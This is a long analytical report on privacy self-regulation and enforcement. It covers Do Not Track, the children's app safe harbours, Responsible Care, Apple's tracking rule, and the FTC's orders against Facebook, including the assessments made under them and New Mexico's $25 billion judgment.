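Do Not Track was meant to be easier than visiting a special page. People would change one setting in their browser, which would then send every website a signal that they did not want to be tracked. The signal could not block tracking, so it relied on recipients to cooperate. FTC staff backed the idea in 2010, and in February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance pledged at a White House event that its members would honour such a signal within the year.

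The plan soon ran into two disputes. Privacy groups thought "do not track" meant companies should stop collecting data, while advertisers thought it meant they should stop using the data for targeting. The second dispute began when Microsoft announced that its new browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers had been willing to accommodate the few people who would look for the setting, but now they faced losing data on everyone who used a popular browser. They argued that a default did not express a user's choice, and the alliance told its members they could ignore the default signal.

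A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, began trying to agree on a definition in 2011. The alliance left in 2013, and the group closed in 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. By then most large websites ignored the signal. California now requires businesses to obey a very similar signal, so the technology was not the obstacle. The industry kept its promise only while few people were likely to take it up.

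### Children's apps

American law treats children's data more strictly and gives industry codes a formal role. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a service aimed at children under 13 needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects most personal information. The FTC can approve an industry group's code as a "safe harbor", and a company that follows an approved code counts as complying with the law.

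*"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. The researchers ran each app on a phone with a modified operating system that recorded which data the app read and where it sent them. Software tapped the screen at random in place of a child. No parent was involved, so any personal data that left the phone did so without verifiable parental consent.

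Most of the apps appeared to break the law in some way. About 5% sent out location or contact details, and 40% sent personal information without standard encryption. Developers also add ready-made advertising and analytics code to their apps, and 19% of the apps sent personal data through code whose suppliers forbid its use in children's apps. Many developers probably did not know what the code did, or had left a privacy option at the wrong setting.

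All the apps came from a section of Google's store where developers had to affirm that they complied with the children's privacy law. Google, a very powerful company, set this private rule but evidently did not check the affirmations well enough. Just over 200 of the apps also had safe harbor certification. Reyes and colleagues found no clear sign that these were better than the rest, and on some measures they looked worse.

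The study measured potential violations, some of which a court might have excused. The certified group was small, and developers with more complicated apps may have been more likely to seek certification. Still, the researchers' automatic test caught many failures that the certifiers had apparently missed or tolerated. The FTC removed one certifier, Aristotle, from the safe harbor scheme in 2021, after warning that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

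### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Privacy studies rarely follow companies for long or have good data on what they do. Pollution is easier to study, because American plants have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. In 1988 the chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, while the industry was still under pressure over the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, safety and dealing with local residents, but at first nobody from outside checked whether they did.

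In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical firms, using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. Pollution fell across the industry, but it fell more slowly at members' plants than elsewhere. King and Lenox concluded that a code without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want a good reputation without doing the work to earn it.

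Slower progress among members does not prove that membership slowed them down, because large firms with old plants may have joined when they faced the hardest clean-up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of lost progress.

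Later reanalysis has disputed this increase. The disagreement is mostly about how to separate the effect of joining from the differences between firms that join and those that don't, which no statistical method does perfectly. The emissions data are also the companies' own estimates.

The same two economists found a much better result for safety in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas ordinary emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so the codes may have helped firms do something that was already in their interest. If so, a privacy programme should be better at preventing hackers from stealing a company's data than at limiting the company's own profitable uses of it.

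In the mid-2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The pollution studies described here cover the years before that change, so they are evidence about a weak form of self-regulation.

### Facebook's investigation of apps

The best-documented privacy programme at a single company is probably the one Facebook began after the Cambridge Analytica affair. In March 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised that the company would investigate every app that had held large amounts of user data before the 2014 change to its developer interface. Facebook would audit any app that looked suspicious, ban developers who refused an audit, and tell everyone affected by any misuse it found.

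This self-regulation took place under legal oversight. The FTC's 2012 order already bound Facebook, and within a week of the promise the agency confirmed that it was investigating the company. But no regulator had designed Facebook's own investigation, and the company decided how to run it and what to publish.

Facebook said in May 2018 that it had looked at thousands of apps and suspended about 200. In *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (2019), it said that hundreds of people had examined millions of apps, and that it had suspended tens of thousands of them, linked to about 400 developers. It added that suspension did not necessarily mean an app had endangered anyone, since many had never got beyond testing. Documents that a Massachusetts court released in the same month as the update put the number of suspended apps at about 69,000. Facebook had suspended most of these because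 the developers did not cooperate, and about 10,000 because the apps might have misused data.

Facebook had presented its investigation to the public as a way of being accountable. But when the Massachusetts attorney general asked which apps and developers were involved, Facebook refused to say, arguing that much of the investigation was confidential because its lawyers had run it to prepare for lawsuits. In 2021 the state's highest court partly agreed, but said that Facebook could not use this protection to withhold the underlying facts.

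New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, took the matter to trial in Santa Fe in September 2026, in a separate case from the one about teenagers. A former employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger about the cost had weakened the investigation (Law360, *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*). An expert witness for the state said Facebook had closed cases on dubious developers without acting (Law360, *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*). Facebook's lawyers replied that the evidence was outdated and that in five years the state had found only one other data breach. The jurors nevertheless found that Facebook had misled the public about its investigation (Schuettler, 2026, *Jury*).

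On 21 October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty and issued his own findings. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the investigation was "willfully ineffective". He blamed senior leaders' pressure to keep costs down, weak enforcement, poor investigative methods and a wish to avoid setting a precedent for future investigations. He also found that Facebook made the promise knowing it could not keep it. The company had kept poor records and had not vetted developers before giving them data, so it could neither investigate thoroughly nor make developers delete the data they had taken.

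Facebook's promise to tell affected users is the easiest to check. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Mathew found Facebook had notified people about only two apps out of thousands. Apps linked to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans, about half the state's population.

These are one trial judge's findings, and Meta plans to appeal. Facebook did suspend many apps, which no regulator had done. But it chose what to count, and the number of suspended apps was little indication of whether anyone had recovered the data or warned the people it described. The public learned why the count revealed so little only because a state could make employees testify and the company hand over documents.

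### How $219.5 billion became $25 billion

The jury considered 34 public statements and found that 26 of them, made between May 2010 and August 2021, were wilful violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law. The statements concerned users' control of their data, outside developers, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally. Jurors rejected some of the state's claims about the removal of harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

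Jurors could count one violation for each New Mexican a statement was reasonably expected to reach, as explained in EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). The state did not have to prove that anyone had read or relied on the statement. For some statements, the jury counted the whole population, about 2.1 million people. The jury counted 43,899,720 deceptive practices in total, and five violations of a separate ban on unconscionable conduct.

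At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the deceptive practices alone would total $219,498,600,000, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Mathew held that the conduct justified the maximum rate but reduced the total to $25 billion, about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta had argued for $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

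| Amount | Per violation | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $219.5 billion | $5,000 | Legal maximum |
| $35 to $40 billion | about $800 to $910 | New Mexico's request |
| $25 billion | about $570 | Judgment |
| $345 million to $3.45 billion | about $8 to $79 | Meta's proposal |

The judgment is about 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue, a larger share than any of the penalties compared earlier. It is also far larger than the $459 million that Meta agreed to pay 46 states and two territories over the same affair. At New Mexico's rate of almost $12,000 per resident, penalties for the whole country would come to about $4 trillion, or 20 times Meta's 2025 revenue. Courts could not apply that rate generally, so the judgment is a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay.

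Meta has several arguments for its appeal. It told the court that a very large penalty would violate state and federal constitutional limits on excessive fines, and that the jury never found that any New Mexican had seen the statements or been harmed by them. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), Meta has also argued that such an award would deny it due process, and that the law does not protect people who were not using Facebook at the time. If the last argument succeeds, the count could fall sharply even if every finding about the app investigation stands. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech".

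Appealing may not help Meta, although delay usually helps a company that has broken the law. The penalty carries interest of 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day, and Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years. With simple interest, Meta would owe $40 billion after four years, which is worth about $29 billion today at the 8% discount rate used earlier. Losing the appeal would therefore cost Meta more than paying now. The interest does not cover the years before the judgment, and by then the oldest of the statements was 16 years old.

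The state's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. The shares were up 2% after the announcement. Investors may expect the appeal to succeed, or may have been focused on the quarterly results due that afternoon. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that Meta has since booked a reserve of undisclosed size for the penalty.

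New Mexico punished Facebook for misleading statements, not simply for running a poor investigation. A company that had investigated just as badly but promised nothing would have faced much less legal risk. Mathew has not yet decided whether to order changes to Meta's conduct, including the independent monitor the state wants.

### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

The strongest evidence for private rules comes from Apple. Since April 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track its user across other companies' apps and websites has had to ask permission in a standard pop-up. If the user refuses, the operating system withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple can also reject an app that evades the rule or remove it from the App Store, which would cut its developer off from iPhone users who rely on the store.

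Estimates of how many people agree to tracking when Apple asks them range from under a quarter to about half, depending on the method. Even at the higher figure, a large share refuse, whereas the advertising industry's own opt-out applied to a fraction of 1% of advertisements. Apple showed people the question and kept tracking off until they agreed, while the industry's opt-out required them to find a special web page.

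Facebook was one of the main losers from Apple's changes. Its finance chief, David Wehner, estimated in February 2022 that they would reduce the company's revenue that year by about $10 billion. That was twice the FTC's 2019 penalty, and the loss would recur each year unless Apple dropped the rule or Facebook found a way around it. Wehner had some reason to blame Apple, since he was explaining disappointing results to investors, and his figure was for revenue, not profit. Even so, few privacy laws have cost one company so much so quickly.

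*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple's rule. The operating system stopped apps from reading the advertising identifier without permission. But the number of tracking tools built into the apps hardly changed, and many apps still sent out other details that could help to identify a phone. The researchers found nine apps using code from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba to create a substitute identifier, which Apple's rules forbid. So the rule worked better where Apple's software enforced it directly than where Apple had to catch developers breaking it.

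There is also some evidence that the rule reduced harm. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bian, Pagel, Tang and Raval compared American postcode areas with different shares of iPhone users before and after the change. Where the share was 10% higher, complaints about financial fraud fell by about 3% more. The method allows for fixed differences between areas, but iPhone users tend to be richer, and something else might have changed in richer areas at the same time. Even so, the study is one of the few on any privacy rule that measures harm to people instead of paperwork or tracking.

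However, Apple was mostly regulating other companies. It sells advertising itself, but it defined tracking as combining data from different companies, which excluded most of its use of data from its own services. The rule therefore did Apple little harm and hurt some of its competitors, which helps explain why Apple enforced it more firmly than trade associations enforce codes on the members who fund them.

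Competition authorities objected to this position. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's pop-up did not satisfy European privacy law, so other companies had to ask users for consent a second time, and this burdened small publishers that depend on advertising the most. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 for similar reasons. Apple disagreed with both decisions and said the rule applied equally to all developers, including itself.

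Apple had already warned in October 2025 that pressure from European regulators might force it to withdraw the feature there.

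## What did the FTC's 2012 and 2020 orders require of Facebook?

Facebook has been under FTC privacy orders since 2012, and it cannot withdraw them as Apple could threaten to withdraw its own tracking rule. The first order grew out of an eight-count complaint that the FTC drew up in 2011. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook had made private friends lists public, had let apps reach nearly all of a user's data after saying they would get only what they needed, and had left photos and videos accessible after people closed their accounts. Facebook settled without admitting any of this.

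Facebook also paid no penalty, as is usual in a first case. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to one, with J. Thomas Rosch dissenting and one commissioner not taking part. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement* (2012), Rosch questioned whether the settlement covered "all representations made in the Facebook environment".

### The 2012 order

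The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) banned Facebook from misrepresenting how far it protected personal information. The ban covered statements about what Facebook collected, how users could control it, what outsiders could see and how Facebook checked on those outsiders. It did not stop Facebook from sharing data widely, as long as Facebook told the truth about it.

A separate rule required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their non-public information in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. Facebook did not need consent if another user who could already see the information started the sharing and the sharing stayed within those settings. That exception may have mattered for apps that collected data through a user's friends. When the government later accused Facebook of breaking the order, it relied on the misrepresentation ban and the privacy programme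 requirement, not the consent rule.

The privacy programme had to be "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. Facebook had to put someone in charge, identify foreseeable risks, introduce controls and test them. The order also required Facebook to choose its service providers carefully and bind them by contract, but this part did not mention app developers. The general duty to address risks was broad enough to include developers, and the Department of Justice later read it that way, but the order did not specify how Facebook should check them.

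Every two years for 20 years, an outside professional approved by the FTC had to assess the programme and certify that its controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, and later ones only if the agency asked for them.

### Why the assessments missed Cambridge Analytica

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) carried out the first three assessments, and Facebook passed them all. In the third, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. Yet Facebook's executives had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated user data, according to a CBS News report on Zuckerberg's testimony.

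The public learned of this conclusion only after the scandal. EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the audit through a freedom of information request. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018), more than half of the 54 pages were completely redacted, and the rest left unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

PwC qualified its conclusion by basing it on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", a phrase quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. PwC therefore compared Facebook's controls with a description that Facebook's own managers had written.

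Auditors call this kind of review an attestation. Megan Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, showed that it can become circular, because the assessor certifies that a company has a reasonable privacy programme by relying on managers' assertion that it does. In an example Gray borrowed from computer security, one reviewer checks that a company has a policy against weak passwords, while another tests whether the system accepts one. The second test is much more likely to find a problem that managers do not know about.

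The order required the assessor to explain why the controls suited Facebook's size and the sensitivity of its data. Gray quotes the assessor as answering that management had developed its own criteria with those factors in mind. Gray also found no sign in the published assessments that anyone had mapped where personal data went. This gap seems especially relevant to Cambridge Analytica, because Kogan's app collected friends' data through a channel that Facebook had built and left open. The controls could therefore have worked as described while the data of tens of millions of people left the company.

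Chris Hoofnagle, in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, had already warned that these reviews tested whether managers' claims were true, and that policymakers mistook them for formal audits. The FTC encouraged the mistake by calling the reviews "privacy audits" in a letter to a member of the public (*In the Matter of Facebook Inc*, 2012).

Facebook gave phone and device makers access to user data if they passed a certification process. In 2013 PwC did notice one weakness, finding little evidence that Facebook checked what these companies told it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook responded by changing the standard for the next two assessments. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?* says PwC appeared to concede that companies could in effect set the terms of their own evaluation.

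FTC staff also complained, in emails obtained by EPIC (2018), that the 2015 assessment did not explain how Facebook's privacy programme dealt with companies Facebook had bought, and they raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment. This may be partly because the 2012 order expressly extended its rules on misrepresentation, consent and deletion to Facebook's subsidiaries, but did not do the same for the privacy programme or the assessments.

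Gray and other outside critics could read only the redacted versions of the assessments, and the hidden pages may describe better tests. The FTC could see more, because it could demand the papers behind an assessment and require further reports from Facebook within ten days. It therefore did not have to rely on the assessments, which were weak evidence.

### The $5 billion penalty

The government's 2019 complaint covered much more than Cambridge Analytica. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook had told about 60 million users they could turn on facial recognition when it was already on by default, and that it had been more lenient with rule-breaking developers who brought in significant revenue.

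Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to the Treasury, about 30 times the previous record for an FTC civil penalty, which was $168 million against the satellite television company Dish Network. Facebook's penalty came to $5.56 per violation, compared with $2.54 for Dish Network. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) noted that the payment was nearly a quarter of Facebook's 2018 profit after tax. Facebook argued that the FTC could not have won anything close to that amount at trial, and the government appeared to accept that it probably would not have won more.

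None of these comparisons measures what Facebook gained. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) cites a 2012 case in which Google paid $22.5 million for violating an FTC order. The agency had estimated Google's gain at no more than $4 million, so the penalty was more than five times the gain. At the same ratio, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to a gain of about $890 million.

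Chopra thought Facebook had probably gained well over $5 billion, because many users would have stopped sharing data with apps if they had known how, which would have made Facebook less attractive to developers. But he published no estimate and complained that the majority had cited none either. Without one, nobody can say whether the penalty met the deterrence condition. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* noted that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, which suggests investors had feared something worse.

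### The duties added in 2020

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) took effect in April 2020 and kept the 2012 order's ban on misrepresentation and its consent rule, including the exception for sharing that another user starts. The 2012 order had required a programme "reasonably designed" to protect privacy, but the 2020 order required one that "protects" it.

**Review before launch.** Facebook must assess the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. If the risk is material, as it may be with health data or products for minors, Facebook must write a fuller statement listing the data involved, what users will be told, the risks and the safeguards. The statement must also list any known safeguards that Facebook rejected and explain why, which gives an investigator something to check later. The Department of Justice told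 the court that Facebook would have to submit reviews of every new or modified product to the government, but under the order the FTC gets the quarterly reports on these reviews only if it asks.

**Outside developers.** Each developer must certify every year that it follows Facebook's terms and must give a purpose for each type of data it wants. Facebook must cut off developers who do not. Google's app store had also relied on developers' affirmations, with poor results for children's privacy, but this order also requires Facebook to monitor developers with manual reviews, automated scans and tests at least once a year. When Facebook finds a violation, it may consider only how serious the violation is, the developer's malicious conduct or record, and the law, so it can no longer be lenient with developers because they bring in money.

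**Incident reports.** Facebook must report an incident within 30 days of confirming that an outside party has obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in breach of Facebook's terms. It must then update the FTC and the assessor every 30 days until it has dealt with the problem. A rule like this could have alerted the FTC to Cambridge Analytica in early 2016, about two years before the public scandal. However, the duty does not cover Facebook's own misuse of data, or sharing that its terms allow.

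Facebook's board must have a privacy committee of independent directors, which must meet at least four times a year and see the assessor without management present. Facebook needs the committee's approval to appoint or remove the assessor, or to remove the officers in charge of the privacy programme. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a committee member over good-faith privacy work, so Zuckerberg, who controlled nearly 60% in 2019, could not do this alone. But Chopra pointed out that the committee cannot veto a product, and that Zuckerberg could use his votes to influence who sat on the separate committee that nominates its members.

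Under the 2020 order, Facebook still chooses the independent assessor of its privacy programme, but the FTC and the privacy committee must approve the choice. The assessor must look for gaps in the programme, identify the evidence behind each conclusion and not rely primarily on what managers say. Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts, so it could not lawfully stay silent about another incident like Cambridge Analytica. It may still withhold documents if it has a reasonable claim to legal privilege. In Massachusetts, Facebook made such a claim over much of its app investigation, so this exception could cover some of the most useful evidence.

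**Certifications.** The chief executive and the privacy officers must certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order, and once a year that the company complies with the whole order. They may rely on their own knowledge, statements from subordinates and certain reports, so they need not investigate for themselves. The FTC (2019) warned that a false certification would expose them to individual civil and criminal penalties.

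The 2020 order lasts 20 years, until at least April 2040, and the term restarts if the government sues over a violation. This added only about nine months. The 2012 order was due to end in 2032 but had a similar restart clause, so the July 2019 complaint would have extended it to July 2039 anyway.

| Weakness of the 2012 order | New duty in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Only a general duty to consider privacy in product design | Review before each launch or change |
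| No specific checks on app developers | Yearly certification and regular monitoring |
| No ban on favouring developers who brought in revenue | Enforcement based on the violation, the developer's conduct and the law |
| No duty to report misuse by outsiders | Reports on incidents affecting 500 or more users |
| No role for the board | Independent privacy committee |
| Assessors could rely on managers' assertions | Independent testing and named evidence |
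| No express duty to be open with the assessor | Disclosure of all material facts |
| Later assessments went to the FTC only on request | Every assessment goes to the FTC within ten days |
| Programme and assessments did not expressly cover subsidiaries | Both expressly cover WhatsApp |
| No regular sign-off by top executives | Quarterly and annual certifications |
| Term due to end in 2032, unless the government sued | Term until at least 2040 |

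Some of the other new rules responded to specific allegations. Facebook must get express consent before creating facial recognition data for certain users. It may not use phone numbers for advertising if people supplied them for account security before the order took effect. The rule does not cover numbers supplied later, but if Facebook misled people about how it uses them, it would still violate the ban on misrepresentation.

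### What the order left out

Facebook admitted only the facts needed to give the court jurisdiction, so the settlement did not establish what the company had done. Other people suing Facebook had to prove their own cases.

The order also did not require Facebook to change its business model. It set no general limit on how much data Facebook may collect or combine, or on its use of personal data to target advertising. Chopra compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. He gave the example of Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook would have to document the privacy risks of combining them, but the order did not prohibit the plan or require users' consent to it.

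The seatbelt comparison is slightly overstated, because Facebook must put in place safeguards that control the material risks it identifies, and the FTC could argue that weak ones break the order. But Facebook makes the initial judgement about what the risks are, and the order sets no maximum level of risk. Proving that a safeguard is inadequate is much harder than proving that a company collected data it was forbidden to collect.

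The last major concession was a release, meaning a promise by the government not to pursue certain claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) releases Facebook, its officers and its directors from two sets of claims. The first is every claim that they broke the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, even if the FTC did not know about the violation. The second is consumer-protection claims under the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but only those the FTC knew of before that date. The federal government kept all its other claims. The release did not stop states from suing, and New Mexico later sued Facebook.

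### The majority and the dissenters

Chairman Joe Simons and two other commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, supported the settlement. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, said it would protect users immediately, deter violations by Facebook and other companies, and put "privacy guardrails at every level of the company". The majority also said publicly that the settlement dealt with every violation of the 2012 order the agency knew about. A trial could have taken years and might have produced a smaller penalty.

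Chopra accepted that a trial was risky but thought it was at least as risky for Facebook. He also wanted the FTC to consider an order to show cause, a formal notice requiring a company to argue why an existing order should not be changed. The FTC could then have tried to limit Facebook's data collection without the company's agreement, although Facebook could have appealed. The FTC and Facebook have since fought over the extent of that power.

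Chopra objected to the release partly because the majority had not cited a single deposition of Zuckerberg or any other Facebook officer or director, yet the settlement protected them all. The FTC often charges the executives of small companies, and it had charged Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive over the same events. Chopra also could not find an earlier FTC order with such a broad release. The government answered that it knew of no other violations of the FTC Act to release. This did not address unknown violations of the 2012 order, which Facebook had the least reason to reveal.

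Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, also wanted to take Facebook to court. According to MIT Technology Review, she warned that the penalty and the order would not make Facebook accountable or restrict how it collected and used data.

The majority had the better argument about the size of the penalty, since even the government doubted that it would win more at trial. The dissenters' objection to the release was more convincing, because the FTC gave up claims it had not yet discovered, against a company whose candour Chopra had questioned during the investigation.

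### The court's approval

The settlement still needed a judge's approval. EPIC and other groups urged Judge Timothy Kelly to reject it. EPIC thought the penalty was too low and wanted Facebook to adopt a standard set of privacy principles, or to undo its purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram. Other groups wanted more protection for children.

Judge Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement on 23 April 2020. In his opinion, he called Facebook's alleged conduct "unscrupulous" and wrote that the allegations suggested "grossly insufficient transparency and accountability" in executives' decisions about privacy. He also thought the allegations raised doubts about whether American privacy law was adequate, but left that problem to Congress.

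He had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and in the public interest, while giving considerable deference to the government's enforcement choices. He could not assume that the allegations were true or replace the settlement's terms with ones he preferred. He found that the settlement cleared "the modest bar of reasonableness", and said he might well have designed different remedies after a trial. His approval is therefore weak evidence that the order was the best available, or that it would work.

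Kelly reasoned that the release took no rights from the outside groups, because only the government could enforce the FTC Act's general ban or the 2012 order. The FTC could also still act on older violations of the Act if it learned of them later. He acknowledged that the release did cover unknown violations of the 2012 order, but he deferred to the government's judgement on that.

Kelly warned that if the government accused Facebook of breaking the law again, he "may not apply quite the same deference" to the terms of another settlement, according to EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020).

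## What did monitoring of Meta find after 2020?

In July 2021, just over a year after Judge Kelly approved the settlement, Facebook sent the FTC the first assessment under the new order. Protiviti, a consulting firm chosen by Facebook and approved by the FTC and the Department of Justice, wrote the assessment. The order had given Facebook until 24 October 2020 to set up its new privacy programme, and the assessment covered the next six months, up to 22 April 2021.

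### The first assessment

The report was about 230 pages long, and the public has seen only part of it. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, described the executive summary, which the news service MLex obtained through a public records request. Protiviti judged the programme against principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It said it had worked independently, without relying on managers' assertions. PwC had relied on managers' own description of the controls.

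Protiviti found that Facebook had made "extensive investments" in privacy and had built a new programme instead of adding to the old one. It considered the programme's overall scope logical and comprehensive. But it found "gaps and weaknesses", concluded that "substantial additional work is required", and thought Facebook had moved too slowly in some areas.

Protiviti wrote in the summary that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, although their maturity and completeness varied. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, later used this sentence when he told the public that the foundations were in place "even if some are still developing" (Protti, in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*). The FTC later cited the same sentence in its case against the company.

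In a covering letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) listed three general observations from Protiviti, the assessor. Protiviti said the privacy department needed a stronger and more independent role in overseeing the rest of the company. Staff needed to think more about risks and controls, and to document them better. Facebook needed to make more use of automated safeguards. The company agreed with all three, and said Protiviti's comments had led to some improvements while the assessment was still under way.

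Most of this concerns how Facebook organised its privacy work, not what happened to people's data. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, reported on sections that the FTC released later, in which a few passages come closer to actual practice. Protiviti found that Facebook had processes for getting users' consent before using facial recognition, and new rules to keep phone numbers supplied for account security out of advertising. It also tested whether outside apps could operate only within the limits Facebook set, but the FTC blacked out Protiviti's testing method.

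The redactions also cover the number of documents Protiviti reviewed, the number of people it interviewed and the size of Facebook's privacy staff. Nearly every specific weakness is redacted too, so outsiders cannot tell whether a "gap" was a missing form or a system that leaked data.

Swift attributed the extent of the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision, which required the FTC to accept Facebook's view of what was confidential unless the agency could prove that Facebook did not treat the information that way. Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021) said the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from the company and the assessor. Hiding unrepaired security holes from hackers is reasonable, but that reason hardly applies to the number of interviews.

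### The FTC's allegations of May 2023

In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the 2020 order. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme and had misled users about outside apps and a messaging service for children.

The first allegation relied heavily on Protiviti's report. The FTC listed weaknesses in areas including how Meta assessed risks, reviewed new products, checked outside developers, handled incidents, deleted data and trained staff. It considered the weaknesses in checking developers especially significant because they involved the same areas as the 2019 case. In a summary of the proposed changes, the agency said the breadth and significance of the weaknesses posed substantial risks to the public.

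The public version of the order again leaves out almost all the details. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* has 1,164 numbered paragraphs. More than 1,000 deal with the privacy programme, and the agency blacked out most of those. In one surviving piece of testimony, a witness said that knowing "for sure" that a feature had never used certain data meant working through a "long tail" of less-used systems. If so, Meta may still have had trouble tracing where its data went, a weakness Gray had suspected from the PwC assessments, but a single sentence without its context is weak evidence.

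The two allegations that Meta misled users are much easier to examine because the FTC published most of the facts. The agency reached its findings before Meta had responded.

### Data sent to expired apps

On 21 March 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would cut off an app's access to a user's information if they had not used the app for three months. Engineers built the feature in a hurry. On 12 April one of them wrote on the company's internal network that Facebook had made "2 years worth of changes" to the product in about three weeks. Facebook rolled the feature out gradually in April and May. Its settings pages later told users that expired apps could not receive further non-public information about them.

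The FTC alleged that this was untrue for millions of people. An app requests data from Facebook with an access token, a key that belongs to a particular user. Suppose that Ben stops using a game but his Facebook friend Ann still plays it. If the game used Ben's token after 90 days, Facebook's software would refuse the request. But if the game used Ann's token to request Ben's data, the software checked only whether Ann was still active, and sent the data. Facebook's engineers had not tested for this case.

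An engineer on Facebook's login team noticed the error on 16 June 2020. Facebook told FTC staff about it on 29 June and the public on 1 July. By then the error had existed for more than two years.

It affected about 17.4 million users, but the data varied greatly in sensitivity. For about 15.8 million, apps requested only details that rarely change, such as a birthday or home town, which an app might already have had from when the person was using it. The other 1.6 million had more changeable information exposed, including the following.

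| Non-public information | Users affected |
|---|---|
| Photos | 95,587 |
| Feeds | 81,865 |
| Friends lists | 49,106 |
| Photo albums | 39,520 |
| Videos | 7,574 |

About 1,300 apps received non-public information between 12 June 2019 and 14 July 2020. The first date is also the cut-off for the older claims the government gave up in the 2019 settlement. The error began in April 2018, so the number of apps that received information because of it may be higher.

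As in the Cambridge Analytica case, an app could get one person's data through a friend. Here, though, that person had once authorised the app and had allowed the friend to see the information. If the FTC's findings are right, Meta's practices failed, but the findings do not show that any developer misused the data.

The case is also limited evidence about the 2020 order. The error began under the 2012 order, and the engineer found it only seven weeks after the 2020 order took effect, before the new programme had to be ready in October. No assessor or planned audit found the error, and the FTC described its discovery as accidental.

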